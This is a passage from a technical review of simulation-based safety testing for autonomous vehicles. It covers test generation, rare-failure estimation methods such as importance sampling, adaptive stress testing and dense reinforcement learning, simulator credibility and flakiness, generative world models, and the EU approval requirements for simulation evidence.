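The score also doesn't account for who caused a crash. In some of the special hazards, other road users break the law, such as drivers who run a red light and hit the side of the ego vehicle, and the Leaderboard doesn't check whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash. The researchers ran the four autopilots on 120 routes and examined 104 crashes in normal traffic. Another vehicle was at fault in 25 of them. Of the other 79, Transfuser caused 37 and each of the other three autopilots caused 14. Even so, Transfuser had the second-highest score on all four sets of routes, behind InterFuser.

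Hazards that look unavoidable may be avoidable. On one set of routes, the autopilot MILE crashed in 55 of 116 cases where a pedestrian crossed in front of it. InterFuser crashed in 4 and Transfuser in 2, so a car could avoid most of these crashes, although both drive more slowly than MILE. Calculating the stopping distance in each case would show which crashes MILE could have prevented.

The Leaderboard and critical configuration testing miss different faults. The Leaderboard places background vehicles at random and starts them from rest, so close calls at junctions are rare. It recorded no merging crashes for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive, while critical configuration testing found some for all three. But the Leaderboard caught cars running red lights and stop signs, which critical configuration testing is not designed to detect.

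InterFuser's behaviour at red lights shows why engineers need both. On the Leaderboard, it often stopped in the middle of the road, well before the junction, and waited through several changes of the lights. This was the main reason it ran out of time on 31 of the 120 routes. It also ran between 0.11 and 0.69 red lights per kilometre, depending on the set of routes.

### Searching for crashes and generating them

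In other methods, a program chooses the test cases. A *search-based* generator runs a test case, changes it slightly and keeps the changes that make the result more dangerous, for example by reducing the time left before a collision. This method needs no theory of junctions and can find situations that nobody thought of. DoppelTest, whose 52 accidents included only four distinct ones, is a search-based generator.

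The most dangerous test cases are often impossible to pass or physically unrealistic. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop. A search may find that a crash always occurs when another car cuts in 6 metres ahead and stops immediately. This test case would score highly in the search, but no autopilot could pass it by braking. The other car's motion may also be unrealistic if the generator moves it along a fixed series of positions without checking that a real car could follow them.

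Some generators use language models to turn accident records into test cases and then vary the details. Others use diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, to produce new traffic scenes that resemble recorded ones. Starting from real accidents or real traffic should make the test cases more plausible, but the ego vehicle may still have no way to avoid a crash in them.

*AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes a language-model system for testing drones. A developer might ask for a search-and-rescue flight through a forested canyon, with changing wind and unreliable satellite positioning. The language model drafts a structured description of the mission, the surroundings, the people and vehicles present, and the disturbances, then translates it into commands for a particular simulator. If the drone loses track of the missing person near dense trees, the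 model examines the recorded flight, suggests causes and proposes follow-up tests, such as a stronger gust or an earlier loss of positioning.

Agrawal and colleagues want developers to review everything the model proposes, because the model may invent explanations or misread a scenario. They also want each explanation to point to specific moments in the recording. These are sensible precautions, but the proposal is an early design without experiments. It also doesn't require that a safe outcome be possible in each follow-up test, so repeated requests for stronger gusts could end with one that no drone could withstand.

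The most useful way to compare these methods would be by the share of generated failures that are realistic, meaning the system could have avoided them and everything around it behaved in a physically possible way. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* asserts that critical configuration testing is much more effective than search at finding real defects, but it doesn't report this share or compare the two methods experimentally. For cars, engineers could start by applying the stopping and clearing conditions to every crash a generator finds and discarding those the car couldn't have avoided. For a drone in a canyon, they would first have to work out the equivalent conditions.

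## Estimating how often a system will fail

Apollo's 55% defect rate at the yield sign came from deliberately hard tests, so it is not a failure rate for ordinary driving. To estimate that rate, engineers also need to know how often each kind of situation arises on the road. Even then, a rate estimated in simulation may differ from the real-world rate.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

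Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, distinguish testing to find faults from testing to measure reliability. The second kind depends on the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the situations that a system will meet in use. If situations of kind *i* make up a share *Oᵢ* of operation, and the system fails in a fraction *θᵢ* of them, the overall failure rate is

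*θ* = Σ *θᵢ* · *Oᵢ*

For example, an autopilot might crash in 1% of crossings when the approaching car is between 85 and 95 metres away, and in 0.001% of other crossings. If 3% of crossings fall in that range, the autopilot crashes about 31 times in 100,000 crossings. If 0.3% do, the same autopilot, with the same defect, crashes about 4 times.

Engineers who only want to find faults can ignore the profile, but they may then spend their time on faults that rarely cause failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems by E. Adams, who found that over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one barely changes the failure rate. Random testing tends to find the faults that cause failures most often first, so it can improve a system more than directed testing does.

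Whether random or directed testing works better depends on the fault. If an autopilot has a single fault that causes a failure in 1 of 10,000 ordinary crossings, a hundred random crossings have a 1% chance of exposing it. If directed tests each have a 2% chance, a hundred of them have an 87% chance. But random testing is more likely to find the fault if it lies in a common kind of situation that the directed tests neglect.

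### What a simulated mile is worth

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and simulated more than 10 billion. The simulated miles are evidence about a failure rate only if someone states how they relate to real ones. The simulated situations must follow the operational profile or have known corrections for any differences, and the simulated car must fail about as often as the real one would in the same situations.

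Estimates based on real-world driving also need a similar justification. The safety standard ISO 21448 includes the failure-free distance rule that Kalra and Paddock used. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that this rule assumes the test routes cover the relevant hazardous situations. Li and colleagues criticise studies that report failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect real-world outcomes.

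### The cost of plain random simulation

The simplest estimate comes from running *n* random test cases and dividing the number of failures by *n*. If each run fails independently with a small probability *p*, engineers should expect about *np* failures, with a standard deviation of about √(*np*). The relative error is therefore

√(*np*) / *np* = 1 / √(*np*)

A relative error of 10% requires observing 100 failures. If *p* is 10⁻⁶, that takes about 100 million runs. At ten seconds per run, one computer would need 32 years and a thousand computers would need 12 days. A large company could afford this for some releases. But if *p* is 10⁻⁹, even a thousand computers would need 32 years.

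### Sampling dangerous cases more often

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by making dangerous cases more common in the test than in real traffic, then giving each failure less weight. Let *P*(*x*) be the natural probability of a case *x*, let *q*(*x*) be its probability in the test, and let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. The failure probability *μ* is

*μ* = Σ *P*(*x*) · *I*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) · [*P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] · *I*(*x*)

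Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged, and the second form is the average value of *w*(*x*) · *I*(*x*) over cases drawn from *q*, where the weight *w*(*x*) is *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*). Engineers can therefore estimate the sum by running *n* cases from the dangerous distribution *q*, adding up the weights of the failures and dividing by *n*.

Consider a driver on the main road who fails to notice the ego vehicle. If this happens naturally in 1 of 20,000 crossings and the tester makes it happen in half of them, each of those cases has a weight of (1/20,000) / (1/2) = 10⁻⁴. If 100 of 10,000 runs end in failure, all with inattentive drivers, the estimate is

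(100 × 10⁻⁴) / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶

Because the weights are equal, 100 failures give a relative error of about 10%, so 10,000 runs give the same precision as 100 million ordinary runs. Engineers can also make some corrections by changing the weights, without repeating any runs. For example, if new traffic data show that drivers overlook the car in 1 of 5,000 crossings, the estimate rises to 4 × 10⁻⁶.

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, if the test can produce every failure that natural traffic can. The best *q* would produce only failures, in proportion to their natural probabilities. Every weight would then equal *μ*, and one run would give *μ* exactly, but constructing this distribution requires already knowing *μ*.

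A good *q* is hard to find for long runs, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its random choices. If a test makes each of 100 choices 10% more or less likely than in real traffic, the weights can range from below 0.0001 to above 30,000.

*Subset simulation*, which Li and colleagues describe, avoids weights by splitting a rare failure into more common steps. Engineers might estimate how often two cars come within 20 metres, how often those pairs then come within 10 metres, and so on until they collide. If there are six steps and each has a probability of one in ten, the probability of a collision is 10⁻⁶. In the ideal case, about 32,000 runs would be enough to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10%.

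### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* is an older method that looks for the most likely way a system can fail. A program learns by trial and error to choose disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of a pedestrian. At each step it receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward is highest when the program causes a failure through the most probable sequence of disturbances.

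Researchers first used adaptive stress testing on aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the method found several categories of near mid-air collision in simulations of a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system. The results became part of the evidence for certifying ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and used deep neural networks to find failures that were more likely to occur, with less computation.

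*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of finding failures in the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck did not collide in any of 2,000 ordinary random runs, but it collided in 94.6% of 300 runs in which adaptive stress testing chose the disturbances. These collisions followed a similar pattern. A newer method trains a diffusion model on the most dangerous 30% of disturbances, uses it to generate more disturbances, and repeats the process. This method caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and involved noise that was much more likely to occur. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash.

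Neither percentage is a failure rate for ordinary operation. By the rule for failure-free records, 2,000 clean runs show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.15% per run. That limit applies only to the assumed noise, which Warner and colleagues based on a sensor accuracy requirement, not measurements. They expect a truck whose sensors meet the requirement to be at least as safe as the simulated one. That seems plausible if real errors vary independently from moment to moment, as in their model, but a smaller error that persists for several seconds might be more dangerous.

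### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues used a similar kind of learning to estimate an actual crash rate in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They built a traffic model from recordings of human driving, in which each vehicle chooses among 33 actions every tenth of a second. In their test, all the other vehicles drive naturally most of the time. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that the vehicle posing the greatest threat makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Changing so few choices limits how much the importance weights vary.

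The main difficulty is training the network, because very few moments in ordinary traffic affect whether a crash occurs. Feng and colleagues removed all the other moments from the training data and joined the remaining ones together, which is why they call the method "dense". On a two-lane road, this removed 99.78% of the time steps.

Adaptive stress testing rewards causing crashes, whereas this network is penalised for crashes with large weights, which make the estimate unstable. It therefore learns to produce more of the crashes that would otherwise be rare in the test but common in natural traffic. When the researchers let the network collect its own training data, it could also avoid penalties by never producing these crashes, and the test underestimated the crash rate. They fixed this by collecting the data with a separate policy that made dangerous manoeuvres with a constant probability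 of 1%.

In the basic experiment, an autopilot drove 400 metres per run. Ordinary simulation needed 190 million runs to estimate the failure rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. The new adversarial method needed about 91,000, or 2,100 times fewer. For estimating the failure rate, though not necessarily for other purposes, 23,000 miles of adversarial simulation were equivalent to 47 million miles of ordinary simulation.

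The speed-up is large, but unequal weights reduce it. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the adversarial traffic as in the natural traffic. With equal weights, the method would have needed roughly 9,400 runs, a tenth of the actual number.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car running Autoware on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, where ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million on each. The paper's highest claimed speed-up, about 100,000 times, comes from these trials. The trials used a simpler traffic model, and the car received the positions of the virtual vehicles directly, so its cameras and other sensors did not have to detect them.

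The researchers validated the method by comparing its crash rates, crash types and impact speeds with those from ordinary runs in their own simulated traffic. The results agreed, which is good evidence that the method gives the same answer as a much longer simulation, but the comparison did not test whether either answer is right for public roads.

### A crash rate for Autoware

Several of the same researchers have since built a fuller test, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The test adds realistic human error to the traffic. Each simulated driver has some chance of briefly overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles, which can lead to dangerous lane changes or missed red lights. The researchers adjust the probabilities of different errors until the simulated mix of crashes matches crash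 statistics.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles for a recent version of Autoware, based on about 3,500 simulated laps of a test facility in Michigan. Human drivers in Michigan crash about one-thousandth as often, at 3.00 times per million miles.

At Autoware's crash rate, ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so importance sampling was hardly necessary to show that Autoware was unsafe. The method would matter much more for an autopilot that drives about as well as a person. The laps also exposed an unknown fault. Autoware changed its path to avoid a car entering a small roundabout and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. The same set of simulations can therefore be used to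 find faults and estimate a rate, as long as the researchers keep track of the weights.

The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00. As with BERT 2, the rates agree partly because the researchers had tuned the human errors to crash data. Different errors could also produce the same human crash rate but a different rate for an autopilot. For example, one traffic model might have many one-second lapses of attention and another might have fewer four-second lapses. An autopilot that always leaves two seconds of margin might avoid every crash in the first model but few in the second.

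Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware the exact positions of other vehicles, so the rate leaves out crashes caused by faulty perception. They name unrealistic sensor data and unrealistic human behaviour as the two main sources of the gap between their simulation and reality.

### Combining earlier evidence with clean miles

Simulation can also help engineers interpret a record of real driving. In Bayesian statistics, they start with a *prior*, a probability distribution describing their beliefs about the failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. When the test produces few or no failures, the estimate can depend heavily on the prior, but engineers rarely have grounds for choosing a complete distribution.

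*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Littlewood, Strigini and others developed for systems such as nuclear protection software, requires only a partial prior. In a 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues start from a statement such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than *ε*". Many prior distributions fit this statement, and the paper's theorem identifies the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

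Let *θ* now be the prior confidence that the rate is at most *ε*, and let *p* be the higher rate that the engineers want to rule out. After *n* miles without a failure, the worst prior puts probability *θ* exactly at *ε* and the rest just above *p*. A system at *ε* is the worst one that meets the goal, and a system just above *p* is the unacceptable one most likely to have a clean record. The confidence that the rate is at most *p* is then

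*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Take *p* to be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and *ε* to be a hundredth of that. The formula gives these distances for 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 477 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
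| 95% | 0 |

With 90% prior confidence, the car needs to drive only a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. The last row shows the danger of relying on prior confidence, because engineers who begin with 95% do not need to drive at all. A weaker prior goal requires more driving. If the 90% confidence is only that the car is twice as safe as human drivers, the distance rises from 69 million to 137 million miles.

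Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence, *θ*, could come from simulation, proofs about safety subsystems and the record of similar products. Failure-free simulated runs would raise *θ*. But if the simulator cannot reproduce low sun, the runs give no grounds for confidence about glare, and engineers who ignore this will start with *θ* too high. They would also count the same evidence twice if they used simulated miles to raise *θ* and then added those miles to *n*.

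A single death makes the required mileage much larger. The theorem also requires a lower limit on the failure rate, since a car with a perfect driving system could still have a burst tyre. After a death, under the worst prior, any car that meets the goal is at this limit, where a death would be extremely unlikely. The 69 million miles in the table become about 1.6 billion if the limit is 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, and 920 million if it is 10⁻¹². Nobody could measure either limit directly, so this part of the prior needs as much scrutiny as *θ*.

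In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that even conservative use of coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. They consider a safety monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. A detailed log of 50,000 decisions might record two false alarms and two missed hazards, while a coarse log would record only the total of four failures.

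### How sampling can mislead

An estimate can be far too low if the test never produces one kind of failure. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) tested several methods on a simulated pendulum that could fall to the left or the right. One standard method learned to push it in only one direction. Over ten trials, its estimates were on average 54% too low, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points. An engineer who saw only those ten results would probably have trusted them because they agreed so closely. The researchers' own method sampled both directions and was 4% too low on average.

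Liu and colleagues' test could have a similar weakness. It identifies dangerous manoeuvres by predicting how a human driver would cope in the ego vehicle's place. If an autopilot fails in a situation that people find easy, the test will not make that situation more common.

Failures that the test samples too rarely can also produce huge weights. In the earlier example, half the runs had an inattentive driver and all 100 failures came from those runs. Runs with an attentive driver have a weight of about 2. If the autopilot also fails once in a million crossings with attentive drivers, the true failure rate doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 99.5% of campaigns of 10,000 runs, no such failure will occur and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In the other 0.5%, a single failure will add 2 × 10⁻⁴, making the estimate about a hundred times too high. The method is still unbiased, but almost every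 estimate is wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in estimating how often a language model produces harmful text.

The usual error formulas also assume that runs are independent. If 100 failures are variations on only four starting situations, the relative error is closer to 50% than to 10%. Many of DoppelTest's accidents were variations of this kind. Road data have the same problem, because one snowstorm can affect a whole fleet. Salako and Muhammad note that a monitor's successive decisions are often linked too, and that researchers can use conservative Bayesian inference to check how much wrongly assuming independence would change the result.

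### Errors that more runs cannot reduce

Even perfect sampling doesn't correct the simulator's systematic error. If an autopilot fails three times per million runs in reality but once per million in simulation, a billion simulated runs will estimate the simulated rate to within about 3%, but that estimate will be only about a third of the real rate.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) divide the difference between a simulated estimate and a road estimate into three parts: the sampling error in the simulation, the simulator's bias, and the sampling error on the road. More simulated runs reduce only the first part. In their illustration, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road situations, a rate of 3.4%. An improved simulator then produces 1,415 near misses in 50,000 runs, a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%.

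That narrow interval is for the rate in the simulator. The 500 road situations are compatible with any real rate between about 1.8% and 5.0%. Zhao and colleagues accept the simulator in this example because the two estimates probably differ by less than two percentage points, which is a loose standard for a rate of about 3%. The comparison would be even harder for crashes, since 500 road situations would probably include none. Zhao and colleagues therefore also want evidence that the simulator's physical models are sound, and further checks as real driving data accumulate.

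## Establishing that a simulator is credible

Running a simulator more times cannot correct its systematic error, so Zhao and colleagues also wanted evidence that its physical models are sound. *Simulator credibility* is the degree to which evidence justifies relying on a simulator for a stated purpose. Engineers gather much of that evidence by comparing each model with the real brake, camera or driver it represents. EU law requires manufacturers to present such evidence but lets them propose how much error is acceptable.

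### Why a realistic picture is not enough

Sifakis and Harel set three requirements for a simulator. Its scenes should look true to life, which they call *realism*. Other programs should be able to extract a well-defined state from it, such as which vehicles are in a junction, which they call *semantic awareness*. Engineers should be able to match the level of detail to the property they are testing.

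A simulator built on a game engine can look realistic yet lack semantic information about the scene. The engine can draw a convincing yield sign using only a textured shape on a pole, but a monitor requires data on which lane the sign governs, where the critical zone begins and who has priority. Developers can add this information as a second description of the junction, but the two descriptions may be inconsistent. For example, LGSVL's scheduler and the oracle used different junction sizes.

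The description a monitor uses also has to leave things out. The rule against two cars in the critical zone doesn't mention weather, so that description can omit rain. The simulator still has to model how rain affects the tyres, because rain may determine whether a car stops before the zone.

A realistic picture can mislead engineers about the physics. A simulator might show wet tarmac but model the tyres' grip as if the road were dry. A plain grey road with measured friction would be better for a braking test, while a lane detection test needs the glare and depends little on friction.

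How detailed a simulation must be depends on what it is used to check. A coarse simulation is enough to check whether a delivery fleet completes its rounds, but it can miss collisions. If it updates positions once a second, a car at 80 km/h moves 22 metres between updates, so two cars could collide in a junction without the monitor recording them there together. Sifakis and Harel suggest using existing standards to link simulation engines that work at different scales.

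### Measuring the parts

The vehicle model is the easiest part to check. Engineers fit a car with accurate motion sensors, give it fixed brake, throttle and steering commands on a test track, and record its position, speed and rate of turn. They then feed the same commands to the model and compare its output with the recordings.

How much simulator error is acceptable depends on the test. Suppose a real car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and its simulated version at 2.2. From rest, the real car covers 24 metres in 4.9 seconds and the simulated one in 4.7. A car approaching at 80 km/h travels about 5 metres during the difference. That hardly matters if the approaching car starts 300 metres away. But Apollo's merging crashes happened when the approaching car started at 90 metres, and not at 85 or 95, so a 5-metre error could hide such a defect or make it appear at a different starting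 distance.

To check simulated cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), engineers place known targets at known distances in different light and weather, rebuild the scene in the simulator, and compare the raw signals. They can also run the autopilot's perception module on both sets of data and compare how often it detects each target. The second comparison is usually more relevant to a test of the whole system, because two images can look alike to a person and still produce different detections.

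Engineers need to compare how long detection misses last in the simulator and on the road, as well as how often they occur. Suppose the perception module processes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of them. If the simulator scatters these misses at random, the chance that any given ten frames in a row are all misses is one in ten billion. On a real road, a patch of shadow might hide the pedestrian for a whole second, or ten frames, even though the average miss rate could be the same.

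TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) say developers should show that a sensor model is credible within the simulator that uses it. The simulator matters because a radar model's output depends on its simulated surroundings. If engineers move the model to a simulator whose cars lack the reflective properties of metal, the same code will produce different echoes.

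Other road users are harder to model than brakes. Engineers can record real traffic with roadside cameras or drones, then compare real and simulated drivers on their speeds, their following distances and the gaps they accept. They need to compare the extremes as well as the averages, since a few inattentive drivers may cause most of the crashes.

Simulated drivers also have to react to the ego vehicle. The simplest traffic model replays recorded movements, which engineers call *open-loop* testing. If the ego vehicle slows where the recorded car did not, the replayed car behind may drive into it, although a real driver would have braked. Replay is suitable for checking perception but not for judging a merge. A deliberately pessimistic test, where the approaching car holds the speed limit whatever happens, doesn't need a realistic driver.

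The last part of the simulator to check is its timing. On a real car, engineers record when the camera captures an image, when the computer issues a command and when the brakes respond. If the total delay is 0.3 seconds, a car at 80 km/h travels 6.7 metres before it starts to slow. Some simulators stop their clock while the autopilot computes, which makes results easier to repeat but gives the autopilot unlimited computing time. This is harmless when testing which car has priority, but it makes emergency braking tests misleading. *Hardware-in-the-loop* testing restores much of the delay by connecting the vehicle's actual computer to the simulated world.

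*A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (Braun, Steimle and colleagues, 2024) points out that parts of a simulator that are accurate separately can be inaccurate when combined. For example, hard braking tips a car's nose down and changes its camera's view. If the vehicle model does not send this tilt to the camera model, the simulator will miss the effect even if both models passed their own checks.

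### Credible for one use at a time

Every model leaves something out, so engineers can validate it only for particular uses. Braun and colleagues define a model's *validity domain* as the operating conditions under which it is accurate enough. They propose writing this domain as a contract with two parts: an assumption *A* about the conditions and a guarantee *G* about the accuracy. Each test case has a contract too, which states the conditions it will create and the accuracy it needs. A simulation set-up suits the test if

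*A*(test) ⊆ *A*(set-up) and *G*(set-up) ⊆ *G*(test)

The first condition means that the set-up is valid in every situation the test allows. The second means that its guarantee is at least as strict as the test requires.

Suppose engineers have validated a braking model on dry roads between 20 and 100 km/h, with stopping distances accurate to within 3%. They can use it for a dry test at 80 km/h that tolerates a 5% error, but not for a wet test or for a dry one that tolerates only a 1% error.

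A run may also leave the validity domain unexpectedly. If the autopilot accelerates to 110 km/h, for example, there is no longer any evidence that the braking model is accurate. Braun and colleagues therefore want to use the contracts to generate monitors that would warn engineers not to trust the verdict. The contracts would also let engineers choose a model that takes less compute where it is good enough and save the detailed one for tests that need it.

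The method does not make the measurements easier. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that contracts with many variables are demanding to analyse. A few quantities such as speed and friction may be enough for brakes, but for cameras "daylight" covers conditions from thin fog to low sun on a wet road, and engineers may not know which differences matter until the perception module fails.

### When identical tests give different verdicts

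A simulator can also give different results when the same test is repeated. Greg Chance and others studied this problem in *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2022). A deterministic simulator produces the same run whenever it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs. Game engines often don't, partly because they split work between processors, and the tasks may finish in a different order each time. A player wouldn't notice a car a few centimetres out of place, but in a test that difference can decide whether two cars collide.

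The researchers repeated runs in Carla, which uses the Unreal game engine, and measured how far the positions of vehicles and pedestrians varied. Collisions and heavy computer load increased the variation. They recommend finding the conditions in which variation stays within a tolerance, which form a validity domain for repeatability, and testing only within them. This domain depends on the computer as well as the simulator, so engineers have to measure it again when they change machines.

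In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Mohammad Hossein Amini, Shervin Naseri and Shiva Nejati studied *flaky* tests, whose results change between runs although nothing in the test has changed. They found that flaky tests were common across five test set-ups and two open-source simulators, and that they significantly altered the results of automated searches for failures. This is to be expected, because a search keeps the test cases that look most dangerous, and some of them look dangerous only by chance.

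The usual remedy for flaky tests is to repeat them, but a few repeats may not be enough. A test that fails in 20% of runs has an 80% chance of passing a single run and a 33% chance of passing five in a row. Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run. In three of the set-ups, their F1 scores were 82%, 85% and 96%. The F1 score combines the share of flagged tests that were flaky with the share of flaky tests that the classifier flagged. Engineers could use such a classifier to decide which tests to repeat, though it would still miss some flaky tests.

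Testers also need to find out why repeated runs differ. They can record the autopilot's commands in one run and feed the same commands to the simulated car in the next. If the car ends up somewhere else, the simulator caused the difference. Otherwise, the autopilot or its sensor data probably varied.

Wind, sensor noise and human reactions differ from one drive to the next, so a good simulator varies them on purpose. Perfect repeatability does not by itself make a simulator accurate, but engineers still need to reproduce any run exactly, so the simulator stores the random settings for each one.

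### Simulators that learn from driving

Engineers usually write a vehicle model by hand and adjust it to fit measurements. Other simulators learn much of their behaviour from recorded driving, and some learn only how road users move. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), Nico Montali and others at Waymo introduced a benchmark in which each entrant generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds of a recorded traffic scene. The score depends on how probable the recorded speeds, distances and road positions were, as estimated from those 32 versions.

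Recorded traffic contains few crashes, so a model could score well on this benchmark and still get dangerous behaviour wrong. Xintao Yan and others addressed this problem in *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism* (2023), where they also compared simulated crash rates, types and severity with real data. That comparison is more relevant to estimating risk.

Generative *world models* produce the sensor data as well. They are neural networks that generate what a car's sensors might record next, unlike the mathematical descriptions that Dalrymple and colleagues also call world models. *GAIA-2* (2025), from the British company Wayve, describes one that generates video from several cameras at once. Users can specify the ego vehicle's actions, the weather, the road layout and the positions of other vehicles. Wayve's researchers measured how closely the generated video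 resembled real video, and whether vehicles appeared where users had asked for them.

In February 2026, Waymo announced the *Waymo World Model*, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates both camera and lidar data. Waymo wants to use it to simulate events its cars have almost never met, such as a tornado. The announcement gives example scenes instead of measured errors. Examples can show that the model produces plausible images, but not that simulated cars skid or simulated drivers react realistically. To check that, engineers would need to compare how the autopilot behaves in matching real and generated situations.

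World models also bring back the conflict between realism and semantic awareness. A generated video may look realistic without containing an exact record of where each car is. An oracle would then have to estimate positions from the images, and its errors would affect the verdict. The positions the user requested are not a safe substitute for that record, because the model may have placed a car slightly differently.

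The simulator and the autopilot may also miss the same hazards, particularly if a company trains both on the same driving logs. Suppose the logs contain a million junction crossings, and a certain hazard arises once in five million. There is an 82% chance that the logs do not contain it. In that case, the autopilot has not learned to handle the hazard, and simulated tests will not reveal this because the simulator has not learned to produce it.

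Prompting the world model for a hazard by name helps only if the model has learned from another source how the hazard looks and moves. Broad training on internet video may teach it what a tornado looks like, but probably not exactly how flying debris reflects lidar. Engineers could check for shared blind spots by withholding one city or type of event from the simulator's training data, then comparing the simulator's output with the withheld recordings. For hazards missing from every log, they would need to stage physical tests or use another organisation's data.

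### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer that uses simulation has to submit a "simulation handbook" with evidence on several matters:

- *Management*: which version of the simulator produced each result, and what changed between versions.
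- *People*: why the manufacturer trusts the teams that validate and use the simulator.
- *Data*: where the measurements came from, how good they are, and how engineers used them to adjust the models.
- *Scope*: what the simulator is for, what it assumes and where its known limits lie.
- *Verification*: checks for programming mistakes and numerical errors, and an analysis of which parameters affect the results most.
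- *Validation*: comparisons with the real world, for example of detection rates, speeds over time or the moment when braking begins.
- *Uncertainty*: how errors in the inputs, parameters and structure of the models affect the results.

The manufacturer must carry the uncertainty through to the final result and add a safety margin where necessary. Suppose a car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, give or take 0.3. From 80 km/h, its estimated stopping distance is 41.2 metres, but with the weakest braking in that range it needs 43.3 metres. A cautious engineer would add about 2 metres to the simulated distance. The regulation also calls for manufacturers to separate uncertainty they could reduce by learning more, such as an unmeasured tyre property, from variation that will remain, such as gusts of wind.

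For models with random elements, manufacturers must report the variance and be able to rerun a simulation exactly. These requirements address the repeatability problem without treating traffic as deterministic.

The regulation sets no numerical limit on the simulator's error. Manufacturers define the threshold in their own analysis and justify it for the purpose of the test. The regulation does set numerical limits for the vehicle, which must not, for instance, make an emergency stop harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid.

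This difference is reasonable because a 3% error may be trivial in one test but change the result of another. But a manufacturer that has already seen how the simulator compares with physical measurements could choose a threshold just loose enough to pass. Authorities could make this harder by asking for the threshold before the physical measurements begin.

A more doubtful requirement is that the manufacturer choose enough validation scenarios for the simulator to perform "in the same manner" in situations nobody has measured. This is reasonable for braking at 70 km/h if the model is accurate at 60 and 80 on the same surface, but much less so for a sensor model, where one unfamiliar reflection may change the result. Elsewhere, the regulation requires the assessment to define the limits within which engineers may use the simulator, which is closer to the approach of Braun and colleagues.

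Approval cannot rest on simulation alone. The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests that suit the vehicle's operational design domain, such as a test of whether it stops for a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h. The authority must also assess the manufacturer's documents about the simulator, but it may choose whether to test the simulator physically. It must not substitute its own judgement of the competence of the manufacturer's staff for the manufacturer's.

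These requirements are still current. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated parking and amended other parts of the testing annex, but did not change the part on simulator credibility.

### The UN rules and when they start

The vote of 24 June 2026 covered two legal instruments. One, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The other, a global technical regulation, falls under a separate 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States.

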